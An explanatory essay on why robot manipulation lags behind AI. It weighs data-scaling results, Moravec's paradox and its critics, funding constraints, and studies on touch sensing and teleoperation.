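Generalist reports the highest success rates. On simple jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones, a model with no pretraining succeeded 19% of the time on average, GEN-0 64% and GEN-1 99%. Each GEN-1 result needed only about an hour of robot data, and the robot folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help. But GEN-1 also had better algorithms and some reinforcement learning, so the jump from 64% to 99% doesn't measure the effect of data alone. The company chose the tasks and says that success rates on others it has tried are below 99%.

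Performance in new surroundings is a better test of a robot's general skill. Physical Intelligence trained its 2025 model, π0.5, on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in around 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The model did better in homes it had not been trained on as the number of training homes rose. With 104 training homes, it performed about as well as a version trained in the test homes.

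Ma and colleagues tested 50 simulated tasks, always with the same 50 robot demonstrations for each, and varied the amount of human video from none to 50,000 hours.

| Test scene | No human video | 100 hours | 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the demonstrations | 87.9% | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| New backgrounds and tabletops | 29.2% | 49.1% | 73.2% |
| New lighting, clutter and table height as well | 7.7% | 21.5% | 42.9% |

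Human video helped a lot in conditions where the robot had no demonstrations, but made almost no difference where it already had them. With the real towel, the video helped in familiar conditions too, raising success from 50% to 80% with the original tablecloth and lighting. It helped more when the researchers changed one or both, raising success from 10% to 60%. However, there were only ten trials in each condition, and a new tablecloth is a much smaller change than a new house.

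In the hardest scenes, success rose steadily but slowly, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in video. At that pace, getting from 43% to 90% would take about 50 billion hours of video, or over five million years. Other changes can also raise success. Ma and colleagues reached 68.9% in equally varied scenes after giving the robot wrist cameras, adding a round of training on human video filmed with such cameras, and training for longer on the demonstrations. Three further tenfold increases in video would have produced a similar improvement.

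They also found that success rose faster when larger datasets added new tasks and places than when they added only more hours of the same ones.

*GE-Act 2.0* provides the broadest test on real robots. AgiBot trained four models on 300 to 30,000 hours of data and tried each on 100 tasks, ten times per task. The rooms, lighting and objects were unfamiliar, and the models had seen no demonstrations of the test tasks. Success on AgiBot's main robot rose with the amount of data, from 17.1% to 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%. The comparison probably understates how much the data helped, because all four models started from the same parts, already trained on more than 30,000 hours of data, so even the 300-hour model had learned from far more than 300 hours.

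The results for separate skills support the data explanation more directly. Skills with more hours of training data had higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.80. Passing an object from one hand to the other had 591 hours of data and a 70% success rate. Zipping had 16 hours, and the robots failed in all 240 attempts. But zipping also requires a precise pinch and a steady pull with two hands, so lack of data may not be the only reason for the failures. Stacking had more data than passing, at 756 hours, but a success rate of only 41%.

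DYNA-2 covers the widest range of data. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the average score on 14 tasks, after some robot training, rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of human video to 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million. Dyna chose and scored the tasks itself and has not released the model. If the lockbox result holds up elsewhere, it suggests that some skills appear only with a great deal of data, and that a smooth average can hide this.

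Human video seems to help least with the fingers. *EgoStudy* (2026) found that adding more video improved predictions of the wrist's movement more than the fingers'. That is a serious limitation for dexterous manipulation, where much of the difficulty is in controlling the fingers.

### The 2025 debate, and whether substitutes are enough

In May 2025 a robotics conference in Atlanta closed with a formal debate, organised by Goldberg, on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published a version of it as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. The two sides disagreed about methods that learn control from large sets of demonstrations, without equations for how objects move.

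Supporters of the motion argue from the history of AI. Researchers spent decades writing rules for language, speech and vision, but systems trained on large amounts of data outperformed those rules in all three. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this the "bitter lesson". Supporters expect the same to happen with handling objects, and results since the debate have mostly supported them, because adding data keeps helping.

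Against this view, Goldberg argues that engineers can divide a robot's work into modules based on geometry and physics, then test and repair each one separately. They can often guarantee that a module will work, which nobody can do for a single large network. He notes that Waymo's taxis and Ambi's sorting machines combine such modules with learning and already do paid work. For the next few years, he advises using this combination to get robots into jobs where they can collect data. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes a similar view that "we'll probably need both data and models".

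Even people who think more data is the answer disagree about which kind is needed. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that human video, simulation and data from hand-held grippers can supplement real robot data but can't replace it. Substitute data is useful only where the behaviour it shows overlaps with what the robot can do. For example, a person might gather a towel's hem with three fingers, which a robot with a two-fingered gripper can't copy. Levine expects this overlap to shrink as models improve, because a stronger model is better at telling a human hand from a gripper and can learn separate behaviour for each. Developers can hide the difference, such as by editing the hands out of the video, but this removes information that a capable model could have used.

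Levine's company has collected a lot of robot data, so he has a stake in that data being valuable. One reader objected that tennis players build most of their skill in drills, which are also a substitute for real matches. Another reader thought that a robot with fingers might learn more from human hands than from robots with simple grippers.

Ma and colleagues tested part of this by pretraining on equal amounts of human and robot data. At 100 hours, robot data was slightly better in unfamiliar scenes. From 500 hours upwards, human video was better, and 1,000 hours of it beat 5,000 hours of robot data. This is strong evidence against the idea that an hour of robot data is always more useful than an hour of human video. But most of the robot recordings came from other types of robot than the one in the test, so the experiment compared two substitutes, in Levine's sense. It didn't test whether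 either could replace data from the test robot, because both models then learned from demonstrations on that robot.

Other experiments suggest that a small amount of matching robot data is very valuable. Zheng and colleagues first trained a model on 50 hours of human and 4 hours of robot recordings made with the same cameras at similar tables. They then gave it one robot demonstration of shirt folding and 100 human ones, and it scored 0.88. Without the first step it failed, even after training on 20,000 hours of human video. In *Motus2* (2026), pretraining on human video raised average success on five tasks from 0% to 51%, and further training on robot data raised it to 84%.

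Human video still helps when the robot gets no demonstrations of the task, but the results are modest. When Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, success on 20 real tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.5%. These results fit Levine's claim that substitutes work best as a supplement, although the supplement has been larger and more useful than his argument suggests. He also doesn't expect operators to supply all the real data by hand. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, he notes that most robot learning still depends on demonstrations and proposes that robots improve from their own experience on the job.

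## The case from evolution, and the objection that the pattern reflects the choice of tasks

The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours (quoted in Gurevich and Blass, 2024, *On logic and generative AI*). The robot model DYNA-2 was trained on a million hours of human video, more than sixty times as much, yet robots trained on such video still struggle with things a young child does easily. Some of the difference may come from touch and practice, which children get but video doesn't provide. Supporters of the evolutionary explanation think children also start with an advantage, because natural selection has improved animal vision and movement over hundreds of millions of years.

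### Moravec's argument

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published the argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In the early 1970s, he recalled, some people who had built successful reasoning programs seemed to suspect that robots did badly because less able researchers worked on them. Moravec thought the work itself was harder. His reasons come down to three premises and a conclusion:

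1. Animals have survived by seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has kept improving both skills.
2. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it.
3. The longer selection has worked on a skill, the better humans are at it, and the harder it is for engineers to match them.
4. Therefore, engineers should find perception and movement harder to reproduce than reasoning.

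Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, thought this surprised people because we are least aware of what our minds do best. Early programmers could therefore write rules for choosing antibiotics but not for gripping a block. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Minsky's short version, "easy things are hard". His point fits the early history of AI well, but it should matter less for programs that learn from examples, since nobody has to put the skill into words for them.

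In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec measured difficulty by comparing computers with people. He estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. In arithmetic, for example, William Shanks spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, and got every digit after the 527th wrong. A computer passed a billion digits in 1989.

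That kind of comparison makes it hard to tell whether handwork is difficult in itself or just hard to match because people are so good at it. Chelsea Finn, a roboticist at Stanford, thinks motor control is inherently more complex and that evolution has made it feel easy. She said so in an article in *The Atlantic* that Low (2023) reposted as *The Reason Robotics Is Significantly Lagging Behind AI*. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) puts more weight on human ability. It describes humans as generally bad at chess, and the champion Magnus Carlsen as merely much better than the rest of us. If that is right, AI overtook people at board games early partly because people are not very good at them.

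Moravec also thought that robots needed much faster computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer needed roughly 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and he expected cheap computers of that speed in the 2020s. Processors with roughly that power now exist, although they cost far more than the $1,000 he assumed. Robots still lag, so slow computers can't be the whole explanation.

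### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil's essay for the research group Epoch AI, *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), reworked the argument. He thought that the age of a skill was not enough on its own to explain the pattern. Communication, for example, is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

Erdil starts with how little information a person inherits. The human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and recording the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four possible kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of what the synapses would need. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes, which makes the mismatch even larger.) The genome is therefore too small to specify skills one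 connection at a time. It could set the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and each child has to learn the rest.

Moravec wrote that the brain encodes "a billion years of experience", but on Erdil's account people inherit a good way of learning from experience and very little of the experience itself. Moravec had noticed this limit to his argument by 1998. He pointed out that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand nerve cells, so a fly may be born knowing how to fly. The human genome is far too small to specify the connections in a human brain, and people have to learn skills such as tying a shoelace.

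If people learn their skills within a lifetime, it makes sense to ask how much computation that takes. Erdil counts each firing of a synapse as roughly one operation and assumes that synapses fire between 1 and 100 times a second:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings a second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second

Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so by the age of 30 a brain has done

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

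Erdil argues that the leading AI systems already use more computation than that in training, and much more data than a person ever sees. If the brain learned no more efficiently than these systems, they would be better than people at everything. He concludes that the brain must have better learning methods for at least some tasks.

The weak point in Erdil's argument is that the systems he compares with the brain learned mostly from text. Their training shows what large amounts of computation and data can do for language, but it doesn't show that a robot would still lag after an equal amount of training in handling objects, because nobody has given one that much. The million hours of data behind DYNA-2 are the closest thing to a test so far. The results support Erdil, but the data include no sense of touch and no practice.

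Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be largest for skills that are old and have made a large difference to survival or reproduction. Selection is slow even for very valuable traits. In laboratory bacteria, antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to become common. Communication is old, but before humans there was little to gain from being good at it, because other members of the species could not communicate at the same level. Reasoning is useful, but it is too recent for selection to have improved it as much.

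He also proposes a way to recognise these skills without knowing their history. People should differ little in skills that have been under strong selection. One mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. Erdil thinks controlling our muscles is harder than language, and language is harder than chess. We tend to rank them the other way round because we call a task hard when the best people are far ahead of the average. He would compare people with equal training, and expect AI to take over first in the tasks where the best are furthest ahead.

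This works for folding towels, which nearly everyone does with about equal skill, but less well for expert handwork. Erdil lists surgeons, plumbers and car mechanics among the workers whose jobs will be hard to automate, but surgeons seem to vary a good deal in skill even after similar training, as do pianists.

### How Erdil's predictions have turned out

In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to take over four kinds of work relatively early: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management. He thought work that depends on perception and dexterity would come later.

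Erdil was right about mathematics, where an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis less than two years later. He also seems to have been right about software. *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (Jang, 2026) describes a year of steady improvement in AI models that write code. Management is harder to judge, partly because Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them. In physical work, plumbers and mechanics have had little competition from robots.

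These predictions were good but not very risky, since AlphaProof had already reached silver-medal standard when Erdil made them. Other theories would have led to much the same list, because computers can check proofs and test programs automatically, and the internet is full of code. Erdil also counts plentiful data as a reason to expect early automation.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied Erdil's ideas to the whole US labour market. Three AI models rated over 19,000 job tasks from 0 to 2 on how much people's performance varies, how much unspoken knowledge the task needs, how much data exists and whether the brain has a better method. Management, science and engineering came out most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction least. This matches Erdil's list but is not independent evidence for it, because the models rated the tasks on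 factors he had chosen. Schaal also concedes that examples in the models' instructions, one of them about debugging software, may have influenced the ratings.

Walking and handwork are a harder test for the evolutionary explanation. Animals walked on land long before any had hands that could use a tool, so if older skills are harder to reproduce, robots should have learned to handle objects before they learned to walk, and they didn't. A defender could reply that handwork also relies on sight and touch, which are very old, but then the age of a skill no longer gives a clear prediction. Robots can practice walking in simulators more easily than handwork, which explains the order better.

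### Which tasks get counted

In his essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested whether tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers. He points out that a test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers mostly discuss tasks on which people and computers differ, and rarely those that are easy for both or hard for both. Playing football is easy for people and hard for AI, so it makes a good research goal. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for computers, so it makes a good product.

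This table uses invented scores, from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard), to show what happens when those tasks are left out.

| Task | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for AI | Do researchers discuss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a photo is bright or dark | 1 | 2 | No |
| Play noughts and crosses | 2 | 1 | No |
| Open an unfamiliar door | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Fold a crumpled shirt | 2 | 9 | Yes |
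| Multiply two ten-digit numbers | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Play master-level chess | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Predict next year's hit songs | 8 | 9 | No |
| Predict share prices | 9 | 8 | No |

The correlation between the two sets of scores is zero across all eight tasks, but −0.96 across the four that researchers discuss. This nearly perfect negative correlation comes entirely from leaving out the other four. The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* makes much the same argument and concludes that the two kinds of difficulty are largely unrelated.

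One reader of that post offered a different explanation for why tasks seem to fall at the extremes. The computation that tasks require varies by many orders of magnitude, but the range between what people find easy and very hard is narrow. At any given time, almost every task is therefore either trivial or impossible for computers, and as computers improve, a task passes through the human range quickly. Go fits this description, since programs went from amateur to superhuman level within a few years.

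Narayanan's objection is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a general law or use it for forecasting. Lambert (2023) similarly cautions in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* that the paradox rests on observation rather than theory. But AI did overtake people at Go, and robots still struggle to handle shirts, so the gap exists whichever other tasks are considered.

### Closed and open tasks

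Narayanan prefers to divide tasks into closed and open ones. A closed task, such as chess, has a complete set of rules, while an open task can always produce a situation that nobody planned for. He gives the example of IBM's Watson, which did very well in a narrow demonstration but failed when people tried to use it for real work.

This division accounts for some cases that an explanation based on minds and bodies gets wrong. Robots can do backflips, which few people can, but many have trouble climbing stairs or picking up a glass of water, as speakers at a conference told Fortune (2025). One of them, Deepak Pathak of the robotics company Skild AI, said that robots are good at complex tasks in controlled environments. Charades is a game, but players can use any gesture they can think of, and the psychologist Gary Marcus considered it much harder for AI than Go.

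Chatbots are the main evidence against dividing tasks into those with fixed rules and those that are open-ended, because they can discuss almost any subject with almost anyone, and conversation is about as open-ended as a task can be. They learned to do this from an enormous amount of human text, so it seems that enough recorded experience can make up for missing rules.

Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. It may be recent, but it builds on abilities that animal brains developed over hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps nothing can reason well without them. Moravec himself had said that reasoning works only because unconscious knowledge of the world supports it. Gurevich and Blass give an example of what can go wrong without such knowledge. In April 2024 they asked Google's Gemini how many animals there would be if two of one kind and three of another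 were put in a closed space. It answered five, and gave the same answer when they asked how many there would be after about a month, although some of the animals might have eaten the others by then. Gemini did better on the same question in early May.

AI models have since reached research mathematics without having bodies, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning needs a foundation of seeing and moving. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the models learned from text written by people with bodies and may have picked up some of that foundation from it.

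In January 2026 Narayanan said that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved", and that superhuman AI reasoning was a myth. Both remarks no longer held for mathematics after the Riemann hypothesis was proved that November. His suggestion that AI reasoning is limited where nothing can check it quickly is close to Wei's and has held up better.

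### Money, people and slow experiments

Researchers' choice of tasks also determines where money goes. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec writes that AI laboratories of the mid-1960s used $10 million computers, while those of the 1990s often made do with personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. Budgets fell as fast as computing got cheaper, so the computing power behind a typical AI or robot program hardly changed between 1960 and 1990. Chess was the most visible exception, because its prestige attracted large computer companies.

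Eric Jang, who worked on robots at Google before leading AI at the humanoid robot maker 1X, made a similar case about the recent past. He told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that investors expected poor returns from robots because earlier robots had done poorly. The article, *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, also reported that fewer people worked on robotics than on AI, that robot companies kept what they learned to themselves, and that one mistake could break thousands of dollars' worth of equipment. In a forum discussion of the article, one reader pointed out that anyone can develop software on a $2,000 laptop, whereas a useful two-legged robot starts at perhaps $100,000. Jang (2024) adds that AI researchers planning their careers rarely put robotics first, for the same reason as the investors.

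It is hard to tell cause from effect here. Investors stayed away because robots had not sold, and robots had not sold largely because they did not work well enough. Some robotics work did have funding. Google supported its Everyday Robots project for seven years, and the robots were tidying desks and sorting rubbish when it closed the project in February 2023, according to Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024).

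Jang's stronger point is about how long it takes to find out whether an idea works. If a robot succeeds with probability p, the uncertainty (standard error) in its measured success rate after N trials is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

If a robot succeeds half the time, it takes 2,500 trials to reduce the standard error of its measured success rate to one percentage point. Jang (2022) said in a talk that one operator could run about 300 trials a day before tiring, so a team of ten needed most of a day to test one idea. An improvement of only a tenth of a percentage point would be practically impossible to detect, because reducing the error to that size would take the same team 250,000 trials, or 83 days. He calculated that a program could go through all 150,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, in 25 minutes. Image recognition researchers could therefore build on each other's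 small gains, while roboticists had to look for large ones.

Robot tests are slow, and they are also hard for outsiders to repeat. Anyone could try OpenAI's GPT-3 over the internet and report its mistakes, but checking a robot result required the same robot and a similar room. Jang asked his audience what the robot equivalent of GPT-3's public access would be, and had no answer himself.

By September 2026 he thought much of this had changed. Robotics had far more people and investors than four years earlier, and laboratories were pretraining on similar collections of human video, so they could compare prediction errors without running a robot. Lichtenberg, citing the data company Dealroom, reports that venture investors had put nearly $12 billion into humanoid startups by the end of November 2026, more than double the record for the whole of 2025.

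That spending can't yet show whether a lack of money held robots back. Much of the money has probably not been spent, and robots funded this year will take time to build and train. Even rapid progress would be hard to interpret. Investors may have arrived because robots were already improving, and the startups are spending some of the money on recording human movement, which people who blame missing data would also recommend. Failure would be more informative, because if several years of heavy spending did little to help robots handle unfamiliar objects, it would be hard to keep calling money the main obstacle.

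Andrei Danescu, the head of the warehouse-robot maker Dexory, sensibly suggests judging a robot by whether it is still working at a hundred sites after a year or two. He told Lichtenberg that anyone can put together a demonstration. Jang's forecast, which will be easier to check, is that the first two or three general-purpose home robots will go on sale in October 2027, though he thinks they will interest only a few thousand enthusiasts at first.

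### Image recognition and protein structure

Recognising what is in a picture was once a standard example of Moravec's paradox, but around 2012 AI suddenly became much better at it. Narayanan points out that the main ideas behind the advance existed in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, and that it was delayed partly by a lack of suitable processors. Sight is about as old as movement, so the advance is hard to explain if skills that evolved earlier are harder for AI. Erdil can reply that AI made up for a worse learning method by training on far more pictures, but then more training data might also help robots learn to use their hands.

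Image recognition is equally hard to explain on the view that AI advanced faster where practice was easy to generate. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, learned from over a million photographs that people had labelled by hand. Unlike a Go program, it could not generate its own new examples, because a person had to label each new photograph.

Protein structure is an even clearer case. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Scientists have collected these shapes in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. By 2020 it held around 170,000 structures, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which trained on them, could predict many others about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. Google collected a similar number of examples, 130,000 demonstrations, for its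 robot model RT-1 in only 17 months.

So progress can be fast even when people have to collect the data slowly. AlphaFold had help that RT-1 lacked, including databases with millions of sequences for proteins whose shapes were unknown. Its task was also more forgiving, because a protein's shape stays the same whatever the program predicts, whereas a robot's mistake changes the situation it has to deal with next. A protein's predicted shape is also useful to everyone who studies that protein, while the right movement for one gripper and towel may be wrong for another.

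Predictions in both fields were also easy to test, even though the data was expensive to collect. Once people had labelled a photograph or measured a protein, a program could score any number of predictions against the result, and laboratories everywhere could use the same test. This supports a weaker version of the view that AI advances faster where it can practise easily, in which the AI doesn't need easy practice as long as its developers can easily test their methods. Robot developers can now measure prediction errors this way, but they still have to run a new policy on real shirts to learn whether it folds them better.

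## The case that hands and touch hold robots back

More data and money will help robots only if their hands can do the work and their sensors pick up the information it requires. Brooks doubts that either condition is met. Shortly before he published his forecast about humanoids in September 2025, Figure and Tesla announced plans to train their humanoids mainly on video of people doing everyday tasks. He argues that no amount of video will be enough, because video doesn't record touch.

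### Why Brooks thinks video is the wrong data

Supporters of the "bitter lesson" expect large amounts of data to transform robotic manipulation, as happened with speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks replies that none of these three started from raw data.

Speech recognition programs typically cut sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands. These steps grew out of work on telephone networks, where engineers had to learn which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image labelling programs arrange the camera's stream of numbers into a grid, then use a network designed to recognise an object equally well anywhere in the picture. That design imitates cells in the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Language models split text into pieces of words, drawn from a set of about 50,000 for English. GPT-3 then turns each piece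 into 12,288 numbers, so that pieces with similar uses get similar numbers.

People already had ways to record and replay sound, pictures and language. Brooks points out that touch has no such history, so engineers don't know which parts of the signal to keep. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Video records none of this directly, so in Brooks's view, more video only adds to the wrong kind of data.

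He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. A policy maps what the robot senses directly to its next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

The comparison with language is the weakest part of the argument, because programs learn both the word pieces and the numbers that represent them from text. Brooks had already made his point about images in *A Better Lesson* (2019), and one reader replied that learned filters had beaten hand-designed ones. The history does support the more modest claim that somebody has to record the right signal before a program can learn from it.

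### Lighting a match with numb fingertips

Brooks cites as evidence two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn another the right way round. She eventually lights one, but it takes her about four times as long.

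The videos show one woman doing one task twice. They suggest that losing fingertip touch may make fine handwork much slower. Lack of practice doesn't explain the difference, since the slow attempt came second. But the videos can't show how large the effect is for most people. They also don't show that the task requires fingertip touch, because she managed it without any. She could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand. She had also relied on her fingertips all her life, whereas a robot trained without touch has never depended on it.

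*The Missing Touch* (Kota, Reardon and Colgate, 2026) cites several other experiments that support the basic finding. In these, people with numbed fingertips gripped objects much too hard, dropped them more often and relied more on sight.

### Putting a person in control

Teleoperation can test whether a robot's body or its software is holding it back. If a person can steer a robot through a task while feeling little of what it touches, its hands and cameras must be good enough for that task, and it lacks a program that can control them as well as the person does. A contributor to the forum discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* argues that teleoperated robots can already fold sheets and move boxes, so a cheap program that steered them as well as a person does would make them wildly profitable.

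In Workplace Insight's *A robot can do amazing things* (2019), the roboticist Amy LaViers describes a colleague who said his robot could do a desk job if a person controlled it remotely. She saw little evidence that robots had the mechanical features to do one, even with a human operator.

In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared people using their own hands with people steering a two-armed robot on ten everyday tasks, with 40 attempts at each. The table gives the average time and number of successes for six of the tasks. In the last column, the controls also pushed back when the robot's arms met resistance.

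| Task | Own hands | Robot, no force feedback | Robot, force feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 22 s, 40 of 40 | 179 s, 32 of 40 | 198 s, 35 of 40 |
| Take out and uncap a pen | 7 s, 40 of 40 | 42 s, 32 of 40 | 36 s, 36 of 40 |
| Pour water | 12 s, 40 of 40 | 93 s, 35 of 40 | 87 s, 37 of 40 |
| Pass a cup from one arm to the other | 8 s, 40 of 40 | 89 s, 36 of 40 | 77 s, 38 of 40 |
| Pick up a spoon | 19 s, 40 of 40 | 231 s, 31 of 40 | 192 s, 34 of 40 |
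| Scoop rice | 11 s, 39 of 40 | 52 s, 33 of 40 | 48 s, 37 of 40 |

Across all ten tasks, operators succeeded in 82% of attempts without force feedback and 90% with it, compared with 99% using their own hands. The robot's body was therefore good enough to do every task, but operators without force feedback took 5 to 12 times as long as they did with their own hands. These results don't show how much of the delay came from the robot's hands, the controls or the missing touch.

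Kota and colleagues isolated touch. They built a robot finger that could only move up, down and sideways, and put a pad under the operator's own fingertip. The pad had 32 small domes that rose to reproduce the pattern of contact on the robot's finger. Operators had force feedback throughout, but turning the pad on still cut their time by 46% when pressing the correct one of two hidden buttons and by 33% when rolling a peg. So the lack of touch accounts for some of the slowness of teleoperation. The pad is also an early version of what Brooks says is missing, a way to record touch in one place and replay it in another, although its 32 domes are crude compared with a fingertip's 1,000 receptors.

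Better touch feedback for the operator also produced better demonstrations. Kota and colleagues trained one policy on peg-rolling demonstrations recorded with the pad on and another on demonstrations recorded with it off. Both policies received images from the robot's touch sensor. The first needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times and the second needed 19, but these are too few attempts to measure the gap precisely. *ViHaTeleop* (2026) found more modest benefits with nine operators. Touch feedback raised their success rates on all six tasks, by 2 to 16 percentage points, but with it they took 40% longer to pass an object from hand to hand.

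Some tasks are hard for a robot hand even when a human controls it. In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked operators to turn a ball or an apple within one robot hand. The hand could move in 22 separate ways and had a touch sensor in every fingertip, and the operators wore gloves that vibrated when the robot's fingers made contact. The operators succeeded in 31 of 90 attempts overall, but in only 3 of 30 with a ping-pong ball. They did best with a tennis ball, which they could brace against the palm.

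A program that had learned the skill by reinforcement learning in a simulator then succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts with the same hand, including 25 of 30 with the ping-pong ball. The hand was capable of the skill, but people couldn't coordinate its fingers through a glove. Hardware may therefore be adequate even when human operators fail, but their failure means they can't supply good demonstrations, which is a problem for any plan to teach the skill by teleoperation. The program used readings from the fingertip sensors, so its success is not evidence that robots can do without touch.

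### Holson's household tasks

In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, proposed a public test of robots' household skills. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set out 15 tasks in five groups, each with a bronze, silver and gold level. Holson thought that robots trained on demonstrations had no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres. A robot can fold a towel despite these limits, so he chose tasks that he expected to require more capable robots. The robot had to do each task by itself in an uncut video, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

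Brooks cited the list as a set of things any eight-year-old can do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence published its attempt.

| Group | Hardest task completed | Gold task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle (gold) | |
| Laundry | Turn a sock inside out (silver) | Turn a dress shirt's sleeve the right way out, button the shirt and hang it up |
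| Tools | Unlock a lock with a key (gold) | |
| Fingertips | Use a dog-waste bag (silver) | Peel an orange without a tool |
| Wet jobs | Wash a greasy pan (gold) | |

The company completed 11 of the 15 tasks, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The robot's average success rate was 52%, but it completed 72% of the steps on average. Most tasks took under nine hours of new demonstrations, and the sock task took about eight. Earlier training on robot data was essential. A model that had learned from images and text but lacked this earlier training failed at every task and averaged 9% progress.

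The robot had simple grippers and no force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had expected a robot to need force sensing to spread peanut butter or insert a key, and that he had "wildly underestimated" what one could do by sight. A wrist camera shows the gripper's rubber bending and the knife squashing the bread, and a policy can learn to judge force from those images.

This is strong evidence that robots don't need a sense of touch for such tasks. It is weaker evidence against Brooks's complaint about training on human video, because Physical Intelligence's new demonstrations came from the robot itself. Video of a person spreading peanut butter may not show how a robot's gripper bends under the same force.

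The robot's skills may also be narrow. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) estimates that the robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key. It turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks, and the company showed no others. Holson warned that a different table, sock or lighting might make it fail, and that each step towards handling more variety seems to need about ten times as much data. Even so, he cut his estimate of the wait for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

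Most of the uncompleted tasks seem to require better hands. Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* lists the dress shirt, the orange, a self-closing push door, and a one-handed version of the key task. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. Better software wouldn't have helped in either case, and a person steering the same robot would have had the same trouble. Holson's second set includes tasks that require even more dexterity, such as sorting five playing cards while holding them.

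### Robots with touch sensors

In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) measured how much touch helps a robot working by itself. They fixed two cheap pressure pads inside a gripper and trained policies with and without the pads, and with and without a wrist camera. Every policy also had cameras further from the hand. For each task, all the policies learned from the same set of about 200 demonstrations, and the robot made 60 attempts with each policy.

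| Task | No wrist camera or touch | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Plug in a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

The robot did better with touch than with the wrist camera on all three tasks, although the difference for the plug could be due to chance. When it only had to put a rigid block in a box, it succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts with or without touch. Touch seems to help most where the robot can't easily see what its fingers are touching. The study covered only one type of robot and one training run per policy.

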